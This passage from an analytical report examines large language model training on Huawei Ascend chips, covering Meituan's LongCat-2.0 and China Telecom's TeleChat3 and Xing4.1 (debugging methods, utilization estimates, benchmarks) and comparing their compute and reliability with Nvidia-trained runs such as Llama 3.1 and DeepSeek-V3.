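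It also matters that Meituan isn't Huawei and sells no chips. By not naming the chipmaker, it gave Huawei less publicity than it could have. But it isn't clear how independent of Huawei the work was. iFlytek and the Shenzhen institute both worked closely with Huawei, and a customer with tens of thousands of Ascend chips would surely get some help too. Meituan had also been adapting its software to Chinese chips since 2023, according to 王 in *美团开源万亿参数大模型 LongCat-2.0，五万卡国产算力全流程训练*, which gave it far longer than DeepSeek had for R2.

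The model card describes the result as "frontier-scale training", which fits the size of the cluster better than the amount of compute used in the run. The cluster processes a trillion tokens a day, which takes about 2.9 × 10²³ useful operations. At that rate, it would take about four years to match Epoch AI's estimate of Grok-3's training compute.

### How good the model is

Outsiders can check the model more easily than the hardware. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* noted at the launch that the weights were not yet available, which made verification difficult. Li (2026), in *Meituan open-sources LongCat-2.0 as China's domestic AI stack gains momentum*, reported the open release on 8 July. The files total 3.55 TB at 16-bit precision, and the smallest tested setup needs eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, so few people can run the model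 at full quality. pipenetwork's *LongCat-2.0-2bit* compresses it to about 477 GB, which in practice is still too much for a single machine with 512 GB of memory. Nugraha found that the configuration file caps the context at 262,144 tokens, a quarter of the advertised million.

The hardware claim rests on Meituan's account of its own infrastructure, as The Next Web's *China’s Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips* points out, and can't be confirmed from the weights. The weights can help show whether Meituan trained the model from scratch, a question also raised about the Pangu models. LongCat-2.0 is suspiciously close in size to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But Meituan opened its preview on the day DeepSeek released V4, too early to have built it from V4's published weights, and the design follows LongCat-Flash. Anyone who suspects an older source can apply Zhang's test to the weights.

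Meituan's benchmark results put the model near the leading closed models of June 2026, but mostly behind them. Nugraha reproduces ten tests, including these:

| Benchmark | LongCat-2.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (repairing software) | 59.5 | 54.2 | 58.6 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 70.8 | 70.7 | 73.8 | 78.9 |
| BrowseComp (finding facts online) | 79.9 | 85.9 | 84.4 | 84.3 |
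| GPQA Diamond (science) | 88.9 | 94.3 | 93.6 | 92.4 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (mathematics) | 81.8 | 90.0 | 79.5 | 75.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.0 | 96.1 | 95.0 | 86.0 |

LongCat-2.0 beats Claude Opus 4.8 on three of the ten tests in the table Nugraha uses (IMO-AnswerBench, IFEval and a web-search test that Meituan wrote), although Nugraha concludes that it trails on all ten. Opus leads by eight to ten points on programming, which Meituan chose as the model's main purpose. Meituan tested its own model and took most of the competitors' scores from their developers' reports, so differences of a point or two are not meaningful. It also left out open models such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which would have been the most informative comparison because it used almost the same training compute, probably mostly on Nvidia chips. In July, TechRadar found no results for LongCat-2.0 on major independent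 evaluations such as Artificial Analysis and Arena.

People had been using the model for two months before its release. From late April, OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models, offered a free model of unknown origin called Owl Alpha, which Li and 王 identify as LongCat-2.0. Meituan doesn't use the name Owl Alpha in its announcements, but it says that a preview of LongCat-2.0 had become one of the three most-used models on OpenRouter. Nugraha also found an example in Meituan's documentation in which the model's output gives its name as "OWL".

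i-SCOOP puts Owl Alpha's traffic at around 10.1 trillion tokens a month, or 559 billion a day. Those two figures don't match, since 559 billion a day would be nearly 17 trillion a month, but the traffic was heavy by either count. xyzlabs treats it as a better benchmark than any leaderboard because developers were paying for the tokens. They weren't, as Owl Alpha was free, and a free model attracts a lot of use without being the best.

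The user comments Nugraha collected are more informative than the volume. One developer had put 3.6 billion tokens through Owl Alpha and found it less clever than the leading models but good at making and following a plan and staying coherent over very long contexts. Another complained that it ignored prompts and was nowhere near as good as GPT-5.5. These are anecdotes, but a developer would not have kept using a model with seriously corrupted weights for 3.6 billion tokens of work.

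## China Telecom's models: TeleChat3 and Xing4.1

China Telecom, a state-owned network operator, has been more open about the faults it encountered than Meituan, which explained how it kept LongCat-2.0's cluster running but gave few details of what had gone wrong. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how China Telecom prepared a family of MoE models for training on Ascend clusters with MindSpore. Seventeen of the authors work at Huawei, so this was a joint project, like iFlytek's.

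The family has models with 105, 438 and 1,119 billion parameters. China Telecom trained the largest on 8,192 devices, and RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware* identifies the chips as 910Bs. The company had announced a model of this size before. Jiang's *China Telecom say AI model with 1 trillion parameters* reported in 2024 that the company had trained it entirely on Chinese chips, which the company didn't name. Liu and colleagues give no token counts or benchmark scores for TeleChat3, so their report is useful mainly as a record of faults and fixes.

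### Checking the arithmetic before a run

China Telecom checks for inaccurate arithmetic before starting a large run, beginning with single operators. Engineers run the same inputs through the Ascend operator and through a reference version on an ordinary processor. The reference uses 32-bit arithmetic for 16-bit inputs and can use 64-bit arithmetic for 32-bit inputs.

The two results never match exactly, so the engineers set a limit on the difference. The limit depends on how many additions the operator performs, because each one can introduce a rounding error. For 32-bit numbers, the suggested limit is 0.0001 below 2,000 additions and rises to 0.008 at 200,000. For 16-bit numbers, it rises from 0.004 to 0.2.

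The 16-bit limits are loose. At 2,000 additions the limit rises from 0.004 to 0.07, and Liu and colleagues don't state whether these are absolute or relative errors. If they are relative, an operator could be off by 20% on a very long sum and still pass. A test like this finds broken operators but could miss a small, steady bias.

Unusual inputs can also make a sound operator look faulty. China Telecom saw this with an operator that multiplies a list of numbers together. Its backward pass divides the product by each number in turn. If one of them is 0.000001, an error of 0.0001 in the product becomes an error of 100 in the gradient. The engineers now set a minimum input value during testing. This makes the tests more consistent, but such small values can still occur in training.

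The next stage compares whole models on two platforms. The engineers start with a very small model on one device and go through these steps:

1. They give both systems the same vocabulary, architecture, settings, data and starting parameters, and remove randomness where they can.
2. They compare the loss on the first step. A difference points to the forward pass, so they save the intermediate results and compare them layer by layer.
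3. They compare the gradient norm, which measures the overall size of the gradients. If only this differs, the error is in the backward pass.
4. They compare the loss on the second step. If this is the first difference, the optimizer has changed the parameters in different ways.
5. They run many steps with the learning rate at zero. The parameters stay fixed, so the two systems should agree on every batch. A difference here can't come from small discrepancies building up in the parameters.
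6. They restore the normal learning rate and compare the loss curves, then add chips and forms of parallelism until they reach the full cluster.

This procedure caught a serious fault before a run on thousands of devices. The loss curves on two hardware platforms were far apart. The first loss matched, so the forward pass was correct, but the backward pass did not match. The engineers compared saved values and traced the problem to a difference in how the two frameworks applied weight decay, which shrinks each parameter slightly at every step to keep it from growing too large.

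Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference. Frameworks commonly vary in whether they add the decay to the gradients or apply it separately when the optimizer updates the parameters. This could account for the difference, because only the first method would affect the backward pass before any parameter had changed.

Such a fault is easy to miss because its effect builds up slowly. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, both common settings, each step shrinks a parameter by 0.003%. Over 10,000 steps, decay alone would shrink it by 26%. The chips had computed correctly, so replacing them would not have helped.

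The engineers also had a second platform for comparison. Liu and colleagues describe these checks as part of moving training to NPUs, so that platform probably used GPUs. A company without a trusted system to compare against would have found the weight-decay fault much harder to locate.

China Telecom repeats the comparison on a separate test cluster whenever it changes how it divides a model among chips. The division should not affect the result, but each form of parallelism can introduce its own errors, which may not stop or slow training. With data parallelism, the program may fail to combine some of the gradients. With tensor parallelism, it may fail to divide a sum by the number of chips. Splitting a sequence can give tokens the wrong positions, and splitting the experts can return results to the wrong tokens.

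### A power-saving mode and other hidden losses

The most damaging fault described in the TeleChat3 report came from a power-saving feature. An Ascend chip lowers its clock speed when its operators keep finishing very quickly, because this normally means its workload is light. MoE models run many short operators when they send tokens to experts and collect the results, so the chips slowed down during training.

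The engineers changed the threshold in the chips' firmware, and throughput on 4,096 devices rose by 25% to 30%. An outside customer could hardly have done this alone, because Huawei controls the firmware. A customer who saw slow chips would probably have looked for the cause in its own code.

As with Pangu Ultra MoE, stalls on the host processors slowed training. In this case, system services and monitoring programs were competing with training for the same cores. China Telecom reserved some cores for training and moved the other programs off them. This raised throughput by 1% to 2% in small tests but by 10% to 15% on large clusters.

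Monitoring also slowed the run more directly, because the programs that check the cluster's health query the chips at regular intervals, and a strict memory-protection mode made each query slow. Switching to a mode that lets the chips access host memory without address translation gained another 3% to 5% on 4,096 devices.

If these gains are independent, they combine to 42% to 57%. A team unaware of the three problems would have trained at about two-thirds of the speed with the same chips and model code. A low initial result on these chips therefore doesn't reliably show how fast they can train.

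Liu and colleagues report high MFU but give no figure. Their timings allow a rough estimate. The 438-billion-parameter model took 39.97 seconds per step on 4,096 devices, and the report elsewhere gives a batch of 16,384 sequences for this model and cluster size. From its dimensions, the model has about 25 billion active parameters, assuming attention of the same kind and size as DeepSeek-V3's. The report doesn't give the sequence length. At 4,096 tokens, each chip would do

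6 × (25 × 10⁹) × (16,384 × 4,096) ÷ (39.97 × 4,096) ≈ 6 × 10¹³ FLOP per second,

or about 60 TFLOPS. That is 16% of a 376 TFLOPS peak and 20% of a 313 TFLOPS one, close to Pangu Ultra MoE on the same count. Sequences of 8,192 tokens would double the figure. The estimate can't settle whether the MFU was high, but it shows how much depends on one missing number.

These timings come from a test of a tool that plans how to divide the model among the chips. Experts had taken about seven days to do this manually, partly because they could use the large cluster for only about four hours at a time. The tool takes half a day to estimate the speed and memory use of many layouts. Its best layout was only 0.3% faster than the best manual one, so the tool mainly saved the experts' time.

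### Xing4.1-Preview

China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview on 23 November 2026 and published its parameters under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (2026). The model has 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, and accepts up to a million tokens. China Telecom's Xingchen AGI Lab wrote its 32-page technical report, *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), with Huawei and the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen.

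The lab pre-trained the model with MindSpore on 8,192 Ascend 910C "cards". A Huawei statement relayed in 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026) gives the same number but calls them NPUs, so it is unclear whether the figure counts packages or dies. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes the software that divided the model among the chips, uses "card" for a package of two dies. By that definition, the cluster had 16,384 dies in about 21 supernodes. If Huawei was counting dies, the cluster was half that size.

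The technical report gives neither the MFU nor the number of training tokens, so the training compute is unknown, but it was very probably less than Pangu Ultra's. A model with 17 billion active parameters would have to train on 105 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times as many as Meituan reports for LongCat-2.0.

The model seems good for its size. 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026) reports two November results from SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark organization. Xing4.1-Preview scored 96.2 on agent tasks, 0.4 points behind the leader, and 73.3 on programming, ten points ahead of a July version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model of almost exactly the same size. But Radar Digital notes that each test covered only six models, and that most of the other published results come from China Telecom.

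### Forty-five wide layers instead of sixty narrow ones

Each layer includes operations, such as normalization and choosing experts, that run on the 910C's weaker vector units instead of its fast matrix units. The lab therefore looked for a design with fewer layers and more matrix multiplication in each.

| Design | Layers | Width of each expert | Experts per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 60 | 1,536 | 6 |
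| Wide | 45 | 2,048 | 8 |

Both designs have 256 experts per layer and a model width of 4,096. Their experts hold the same total number of parameters, because 60 × 1,536 = 45 × 2,048, and both have about 17 billion active parameters. The wide design has fewer attention blocks but uses more of its experts, which by a rough count moves about 2 billion active parameters from attention to the experts.

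The wide design trained about 10% faster, processed prompts 20% faster and generated text 11% faster. The lab states that the design preserved the model's quality, but *TeleChat to Xing4* does not compare training loss or test scores between the two designs. Depth can help a model learn, so the wide design may have lost some quality. Huawei made a similar choice with Pangu Ultra MoE.

### Sharding inside each supernode

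The lab also replaced pipeline parallelism with hybrid sharding, which saves memory without splitting the layers into stages and so has no pipeline bubble.

Each supernode holds at least one complete copy of the model, with every layer split into shards stored on different chips. Before computing a layer, the chips that share it send each other their shards, and afterward they delete the ones they received. In the backward pass they gather the shards again, compute the gradients, and add them up so that each chip keeps only the sums for its own shard. All this traffic stays on the supernode's fast network. The supernodes exchange only the gradient sums over the slower network, which keeps their copies identical.

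A supernode has ample memory for a model of this size. At 14 bytes per parameter, the model and its optimizer data take up 4 TB of the supernode's 49 TB. Traffic between supernodes is also modest. If 256 chips share one copy, as in the lab's test, each has about 4.5 GB of 32-bit gradients to combine. At 25 GB/s, the speed of the older 910B cluster's network, the exchange takes about a third of a second. Chips can do most of it during the backward pass, and the program waits only at the end for the exchanges to finish.

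Sun and colleagues also removed a copying step within supernodes. PyTorch's standard version copies many small pieces into one block before sending them and unpacks them afterwards, which makes sense on an ordinary network because each message has a high fixed overhead. A supernode handles small messages well, so the new version sends each piece directly from where it is stored and combines messages only between supernodes.

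The lab measured the effect on 1,024 NPUs, using sequences of 262,144 tokens:

| Setup | Time per step |
|---|---|
| Four-stage pipeline | 36.4 s |
| Four-stage pipeline with interleaved slices | 34.2 s |
| Hybrid sharding, no pipeline | 31.8 s |
| The same, without duplicate work in the optimizer | 28.9 s |
| The same, with selective recomputation added | 26.9 s |
| Early indexer gradients instead of selective recomputation | 24.5 s |

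The lab claims in its abstract that removing the pipeline raised throughput by 16.1%, and 量子位 repeats the figure. The increase calculated from the step times is 14.5%. The gain is only 7.5% over the interleaved pipeline, which Huawei had already used for both large Pangu models.

Hybrid sharding may save even less time in ordinary pre-training. The test used only 16 sequences per step, eight for each of the two pipelines, so by the usual formula the simple pipeline was idle for 3/11 of the time, or 9.9 of the 36.4 seconds. Hybrid sharding saved 4.6 seconds, so its overhead apparently cancelled about half of the possible gain. Most pre-training uses short sequences and many more of them, which keeps the pipeline busier. Pangu Ultra MoE's pipeline, for example, was idle for only 10.5% of the time.

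The published tests also make little use of the slow network between supernodes. If the 1,024 NPUs are dies, they would fill one supernode and a third of another. Sun and colleagues' largest test used 384 packages, which is one supernode. In that test, a 505-billion-parameter model, apparently openPangu-2.0-Pro, processed 421,000 tokens a second, and sharding traffic took up 2.9% of the step. The production run on 8,192 cards is better evidence that the method works between supernodes, but the lab hasn't published the run's speed.

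Sun and colleagues' figures imply a utilization of about 17%, leaving out attention, if the peak is the roughly 353 TFLOPS they used in another test on the 910C. With 18 billion active parameters, 421,000 tokens a second is about 59 TFLOPS per die. The 353 TFLOPS peak matches 24 cores running at 1.8 GHz, each doing 8,192 operations per cycle. CSET counts 8,704 operations per cycle for each core, so Huawei's engineers seem to have left out the vector units. They also count attention only to earlier tokens. Both choices are sensible, and their attention count is stricter than the one that Pangu Ultra MoE's reported MFU seems to require.

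### Less repeated work

The other rows in the table show the further speedups after the change in layout. Xing4.1 uses Muon, an optimizer that has to process a whole matrix at once. Several chips each held part of a matrix, and each one assembled the whole matrix and repeated the same calculation. Having one chip do the calculation and send the others their parts cut the step time by 9.1%.

For selective recomputation, the lab treats the choice of what to keep as the knapsack problem from mathematics. If keeping the output of operator *i* saves *tᵢ* milliseconds and takes *mᵢ* megabytes, the program looks for the choice that maximizes

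Σ *xᵢtᵢ*, subject to Σ *xᵢmᵢ* ≤ *M*,

where *xᵢ* is 1 for an output the chip keeps and 0 otherwise, and *M* is the free memory. The best candidates are not the largest outputs. The indexer, which picks the earlier tokens that each token attends to, takes 21.5 milliseconds and produces 48 MB. The sparse attention that follows takes 13.5 milliseconds and produces 516 MB. Per megabyte, keeping the indexer's output saves 17 times as much.

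The largest gain came from computing the indexer's gradients early. The indexer has its own training loss, so its backward pass doesn't need to wait for the rest of the model. Running it layer by layer freed memory sooner, avoided some repeated computation and cut the step time by 15.2%.

Contention on the host processors persisted. Reserving cores for training improved performance by 1% to 2% on 512 accelerators and 5% to 10% on 8,192. The gain grows with the cluster because one late server holds up all the others. If each server has a 0.1% chance of a delay on a given step, at least one of 64 servers is late on 6% of steps, and at least one of 1,024 is late on 64%. The lab describes an experiment with six configurations to separate the effects of these measures, but publishes only their combined effect.

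### The livestream claims

On 28 November, China Telecom's team answered questions about the training in a livestream organized with the news agency Xinhua and 量子位. 量子位's article gives several figures from the livestream that are not in the technical report.

The team said that its 910C system reached 60% of Nvidia's performance at "equivalent computing power" before tuning and 93% afterwards. The article doesn't name the Nvidia chip, the model or the software in the comparison. "Equivalent computing power" most likely means equal theoretical peaks, in which case the 93% compares the share of peak performance each system achieved. A 910C has a peak of 752 TFLOPS and an H200 has 989, so under that reading it would take about 1,400 Huawei chips to match 1,000 H200s. If the team instead meant one 910C against one H200, the 910C's utilization would have to be 22% higher than the H200's, which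 is much harder to believe.

量子位 compares the 60% with a claim that had circulated in the industry, that an untuned 910B managed only one-fifteenth of an H200's performance. This comparison exaggerates the progress if the 60% is measured at equal computing power and the one-fifteenth is measured chip against chip. A 910B has 38% of an H200's peak computing power, so one-fifteenth of the performance per chip is about 18% at equal computing power. The improvement would then be from 18% to 60%, which is still large but about threefold rather than ninefold.

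The rise from 60% to 93% is also larger than the published changes explain. 量子位 reports an end-to-end gain of 15% to 30% from the new training system, which would raise 60% to between 69% and 78%. The team mentioned work on faster operators, which may account for the rest. iFlytek also reached 93% a year earlier, but it compared the 910B with the much older A800.

The team reported an overall availability of more than 96% and compared it with about 90% for Meta's Llama, trained on more than 16,000 Nvidia GPUs. The article doesn't include the team's definition of availability, which can mean the share of time the machines work, the job runs, or the job makes progress that survives into the final model. Reflection's 77% for Beam uses the last and strictest definition.

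Cluster size also affects availability. With equally reliable chips and equally fast recovery, a cluster half as large stops half as often, so 90% availability on 16,384 chips would become about 95% on 8,192. If the team's figure refers to the cluster that trained Xing4.1, most of its lead over Llama in availability could come from having fewer chips.

The team also said it had cut recovery from a fault from three hours to minutes. If its chips failed as often as those in Reflection's Nvidia cluster, a cluster of 8,192 would stop every 3.8 hours. It would be running 96% of the time with ten-minute recoveries, but only 56% with three-hour recoveries. The reported 96% availability is therefore believable even if Ascend chips are no more reliable than Nvidia's, but it probably describes the cluster after the improvement and not the whole run. China Telecom hasn't published the number of faults,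 which would show how reliable the chips are.

### Faults that appeared at a trillion parameters

China Telecom is now training trillion-parameter models in the same series. During the livestream, the team showed the monitoring screen of a run on a cluster of about 10,000 Chinese chips and described two problems that it had not seen with the 285-billion-parameter model.

In one case, the larger model had a lower training loss than the smaller one but did worse on tests. The team traced this to the inference software, which runs the model during tests, giving slightly different results from the training software for the same input. According to 量子位, the team had tolerated differences in the second decimal place. The team then compared the two systems layer by layer, from the feed-forward blocks to attention, and reduced the difference to 8 × 10⁻⁸, after which the scores returned to normal.

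That standard is very strict, at about the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic, whereas BF16 numbers are accurate only to about 0.4%. The TeleChat3 report's limits are far looser, at up to 0.2, although they apply to single operators. The team didn't explain why the smaller model had been unaffected. The reason may be how the models choose experts. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny error can send a token to the wrong one, and this has more chances to happen in a model with more experts and layers.

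The parameters may have been good and only the inference software wrong, which would explain both the low training loss and the poor test scores. But the team could not have judged the model reliably until it found the cause, and might have stopped a training run that was working.

The other problem was in the data, where some text that had caused no trouble for the smaller model produced spikes in the larger one. As with DeepSeek-V4's loss spikes, the hardware may not have been the cause.

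The team called training at this size a no man's land, which is odd because China Telecom had already announced trillion-parameter models in 2024 and 2025. Perhaps the earlier runs were too short to expose the difficulties, or the team tested those models less thoroughly.

*TeleChat to Xing4* confirms that trillion-parameter training is under way on Ascend, but doesn't give the number of active parameters, the amount of training data or when training began. According to Radar Digital, China Telecom had not announced a release date for the model as of the end of November.

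## How the Ascend runs compare with each other and with Nvidia runs

China Telecom's trillion-parameter run is unfinished, but eleven earlier attempts to train or retrain language models on Ascend are documented well enough to compare. The table leaves out Huawei's smaller openPangu models and image models such as GLM-Image. Training compute is estimated with the 6*ND* rule and covers pre-training only. The MFU figures are the developers' own.

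| Model and developer | Date | Chips | Parameters (active) | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | MFU | Stage on Ascend | Huawei's part | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra, Huawei | Apr 2025 | 8,192 × 910B | 135B (all) | 13.2T | 1.07 × 10²⁵ | 52% | Pre- and post-training | Developer | The paper's arithmetic |
| Spark X1, iFlytek | Apr 2025 | 910B, number unknown | 70B (unknown) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Pre- and post-training | Joint team of several hundred | Very little |
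| Pangu Ultra MoE, Huawei | May 2025 | About 6,000 × 910B, later 10,000 | 718B (39B) | About 18T | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 30%, later 41% | Pre- and post-training | Developer | Weights of an updated version |
| Pangu Pro MoE, Huawei | Jun 2025 | About 4,000, probably 910B | 72B (16B) | 13T | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | Unknown | Pre- and post-training, origin disputed | Developer | Weights |
| R2 attempt, DeepSeek | Aug 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Engineers on site | Nothing |
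| TeleChat3, China Telecom | Dec 2025 | 8,192 × 910B | 1,119B (unknown) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Pre-training | Co-authors | The methods |
| V4-Flash, DeepSeek | Apr 2026 | Unknown | 284B (13B) | 32T | 2.5 × 10²⁴, Ascend's share unknown | Unknown | "Part of the training" | Unknown | Weights |
| LongCat-2.0, Meituan | Jun 2026 | 50,000, very probably 910C dies | 1.6T (48B) | Over 35T | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Unknown | Pre- and post-training | Unknown | Weights |
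| V4-Pro, Shenzhen Loop Area Institute | Jul 2026 | Roughly 1,000 910C dies | 1.6T (49B) | Unknown, but few | Unknown, but small | 34% | Post-training only | Partner | Starting weights and methods |
| openPangu-2.0-Pro, Huawei | Jul 2026 | 910B, number unknown | 505B (18B) | About 34T | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | Unknown | Pre- and post-training | Developer | Weights and training code |
| Xing4.1-Preview, China Telecom | Nov 2026 | 8,192 × 910C, packages or dies | 285B (17B) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Pre-training at least | Co-authors | Weights |

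Only three of the eleven entries include an MFU, and only six include a token count. Published weights and training code let outsiders check how good a model is, where it came from and how fast it trains, but not how many chips a past run used or how often it stopped.

### Speed per chip

Among dense models, Llama 3.1 405B is the natural comparison for Pangu Ultra because Meta also measured its training speed on 8,192 chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 430 TFLOPS per Nvidia H100, or 43% of the chip's 989 TFLOPS peak. On 16,384 chips, the speed was 400 TFLOPS per chip and the MFU was 41%.

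Pangu Ultra's reported 52% utilization looks better than Llama 3.1 405B's, but Huawei may have calculated it from too low a peak speed, in which case the real figure could be as low as 35%. The Ascend and H100 clusters were probably used about equally well. But each Ascend 910B ran at between 133 and 196 TFLOPS, so 8,192 of them would need 270 to 400 days to repeat Llama 3.1 405B's training, compared with about 125 days for 8,192 H100s.

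For MoE models, DeepSeek-V3 is the best comparison, because Pangu Ultra MoE has nearly the same design. DeepSeek's technical report for V3 gives no MFU, but it does give the time taken, 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens. The GPUs were H800s, a version of the H100 for China with slower links and the same 16-bit peak. With 37 billion active parameters, each one did

(6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 10¹²) ÷ (180,000 × 3,600) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

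DeepSeek-V3's training works out to 343 TFLOPS, or 35% of the peak. Including the computation for attention to earlier tokens raises this to 39%, which matches the figure DeepSeek later published in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). Pangu Ultra MoE reached 15% of a 376 TFLOPS peak, or 17% with that attention included.

Part of DeepSeek's advantage comes from 8-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplication in FP8, for which the H800's peak is twice as high. Measured against that peak, V3's MFU would be 17%, so DeepSeek's engineers may not have kept their chips much busier than Huawei's did. But the 910B can't train in FP8, and the difference in output is large however utilization is measured. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s processed 3.2 million tokens per second, more than twice as many as Huawei's 6,000 or so 910Bs.

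Slow links between servers explain less of the gap between the Ascend and Nvidia runs than the raw bandwidth figures suggest. An H800 has 50 GB/s to other servers, twice as much as a 910B, but it computes 2.6 times as fast, so it has less bandwidth per operation. DeepSeek reduced the traffic by sending tokens to their experts in 8-bit form and by limiting each token to four servers. Huawei's biggest gain came from fixing stalls on the host processors, which don't depend on network speed.

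Reflection's Beam, an MoE model from 2026, provides a newer Nvidia baseline than V3, which dates from 2024. The figures in the table below are based on six operations per active parameter and exclude attention, though Meta's and Huawei's figures for the two dense models may include it. Including attention adds at most 8% for Llama at 8,000 tokens of context.

| Run | Type | Chip | Useful TFLOPS per chip | 16-bit peak | MFU |
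|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | Dense | H100 | 430 | 989 | 43% |
| Pangu Ultra, 2025 | Dense | 910B | 133–196 | 376 | 35–52% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | MoE | H800 | 343 | 989 | 35% |
| Beam, 2026 | MoE | GB300 | About 460 | About 2,200 | 21% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, 2025 | MoE | 910B | 56 | 376 | 15% |
| LongCat-2.0, 2026 | MoE | 910C, per die | 67 | 376 | 18% |
| openPangu-2.0-Pro, test on one supernode, 2026 | MoE | 910C, per die | 59 | 376 | 16% |

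The GB300's speed and peak in the table are estimates from Reflection's utilization figures and its total training compute.

Beam and LongCat-2.0 were trained at almost the same MFU, but each GB300 in the Beam run did about seven times as much useful arithmetic per second as a 910C die in the LongCat-2.0 run, and more than three times as much as a whole 910C package. This is because MFU is measured against a chip's own peak, and the GB300's peak is much higher. At LongCat-2.0's speed per package, Meituan would need about 21,000 packages to match Reflection's 6,144 GPUs.

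Each of those extra chips can fail and stop the rest. They can also leave the pipeline idle for longer. If Huawei had doubled Pangu Ultra's cluster without enlarging the batch, the share of time lost to this idling, called the bubble, would have risen from 6.8% to 12.7%.

A low MFU is also more excusable on a very fast chip, because memory and networks are more likely to limit its speed. LongCat's 18% is therefore not a good result just because it is close to Beam's 21%. DeepSeek-V3 is the more demanding comparison, because it was trained on chips with peak throughput closer to the 910C's.

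### Interruptions

Meta published the most useful record of failures in a large training run. Over 54 days, training of Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 stops for maintenance and upgrades. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused roughly 78% of them. Even so, effective training took up more than 90% of the time, and engineers had to intervene heavily only three times.

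The GPU hours give a rough check on that 90%. Meta's model card lists 30.84 million H100 hours for the model. Dividing 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations by that time gives an average of 342 TFLOPS per chip, about 85% of the 400 TFLOPS Meta measured while the large cluster was running. The hours may include post-training and other work, so the 85% agrees reasonably well with the 90%.

To compare clusters of different sizes, one can multiply the number of chips by the hours run and divide by the number of stops. Llama's run had one unexpected stop per 51,000 chip-hours, and Reflection's Beam, on newer hardware, had one recovery per 31,000. A cluster of 8,192 chips would stop every 6.2 hours at Llama's rate and every 3.8 hours at Beam's. Estimates for Ascend that start from Beam's rate are therefore somewhat pessimistic by Nvidia's standards.

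No report on an Ascend run gives the three numbers required for this calculation. Huawei's papers describe smooth loss curves but leave out interruptions to training. Meituan reports that it cut daily failures by more than 70% but doesn't give the original number.

China Telecom's 96% availability is the most specific figure, but it is consistent with a wide range of failure rates. If it means the share of time the job was running, the average time between stops was 24 times the average recovery time, which China Telecom gives only as "minutes". With five-minute recoveries, a job on 8,192 chips would stop every two hours, or once per 16,000 chip-hours, about twice Beam's rate. With 20-minute recoveries, it would stop every eight hours, or once per 66,000 chip-hours, a lower rate than Llama's.

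DeepSeek's report on V3, which was trained on Nvidia GPUs, also omits interruptions. It gives 2.664 million GPU hours for pre-training, exactly 14.8 times the 180,000 hours it gives per trillion tokens. The total therefore appears to be that rate multiplied by the 14.8 trillion training tokens, with no allowance for restarts. DeepSeek does report that V3 had no irrecoverable loss spikes and needed no rollbacks, and Meituan reports much the same for LongCat-2.0. The missing failure counts are therefore weak evidence that Ascend clusters fail often, but without them the claim that the clusters are reliable is unsupported.

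### How far the runs are from the frontier

The largest documented Ascend runs, Pangu Ultra and LongCat-2.0, each used a little over a quarter of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. In the abstract of their TeleChat3 report, Liu and colleagues describe scaling to "frontier model sizes". That is fair for parameter count, but they give no token count from which to calculate training compute.

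The largest Ascend runs may be closer to the present frontier in training compute than outsiders had assumed. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than ten times as much as either of the largest Ascend runs. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports a similar statement from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who added that these models include some that advanced the frontier and that some used far less compute.

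backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure also covers post-training. The Ascend totals cover only pre-training, so the gap in pre-training alone must be smaller.

But the exceptions to "most" may be the strongest models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's Fable models probably used more, and guesses from outside the company that Fable 5.0 used 3 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. By these estimates, the largest models took roughly 30 to 50 times as much compute as any documented Ascend run.

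At a trillion tokens a day, Meituan's cluster would take about 11 months to perform 10²⁶ operations training a model like LongCat-2.0, and nearly five years to perform 5 × 10²⁶. An 11-month run is impractical, but a cluster three times as large could finish it in under four months if each chip ran as fast. Whether an Ascend cluster could train a frontier-scale model therefore depends largely on whether frontier scale means 10²⁶ operations or 5 × 10²⁶.

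Compute is an imperfect measure of the gap. McCandlish in effect told IT之家's readers to count algorithms too, since much of the recent gain in capabilities came from better methods. LongCat-2.0 is a much better model than Llama 3.1 405B despite its smaller run. Better methods help developers with slow chips, provided their methods are as good as the leaders'. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than other companies. If so, a competitor would need more compute than Anthropic to make an equally good model.

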